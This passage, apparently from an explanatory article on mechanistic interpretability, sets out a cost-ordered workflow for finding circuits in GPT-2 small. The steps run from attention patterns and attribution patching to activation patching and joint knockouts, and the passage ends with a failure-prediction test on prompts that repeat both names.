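Nanda's main criticism is that the study used only sentences built for the task, so the same heads might behave quite differently on other text, as head 10.7 turned out to do. The account is therefore best read as a good partial description of how GPT-2 small handles one type of sentence.

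### An order of work

The case suggests starting with the cheap readings and saving exact interventions for the heads those readings single out. These are the costs for one pair of 15-token prompts in a model with 144 heads:

| Step | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns and direct logit attribution | Propose what the late heads do | 1 forward pass |
| Attribution patching | Rank all heads at all positions | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass |
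| Activation patching of the 50 top-ranked | Test the ranking | 50 forward passes |
| Activation patching of every head at every position | Test without a ranking | 2,160 forward passes |
| Joint knockouts | Look for substitutes | 1 forward pass per combination |

The activation patching rows leave out the run that records the activations to import, because attribution patching has already done that run. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes, or about 1/540 of the computation of the full search. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Nanda puts the reduction at a factor of 30,000.

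The first step should use the attention pattern and the direct effect together, because the pattern suggests which token a head reads and the direct effect shows whether reading it helps the answer. Neither captures the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, so the ranking in the second step should cover all layers, whatever the first step found. The ranking should use the outputs of single heads, where the estimate worked well. Exact patching should be used for the residual stream, since it needs only 180 forward passes for 12 layers and 15 positions.

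The metric should stay the same throughout. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference because most effects add roughly linearly in logits. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere, which can make a circuit look more localised than it is.

There are 487,344 ways to choose three of 144 heads, too many to test every joint knockout, so the candidates have to come from the earlier steps. The most useful candidates are heads that read the same token or write in the same direction. The forward pass that performs a knockout can also record what every later head writes, so repeating direct logit attribution on that pass shows which heads compensate for the knockout, with almost no extra compute.

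A last test is to predict a failure on new text. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. On the prompts that repeated both names, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original prompts could not have shown.
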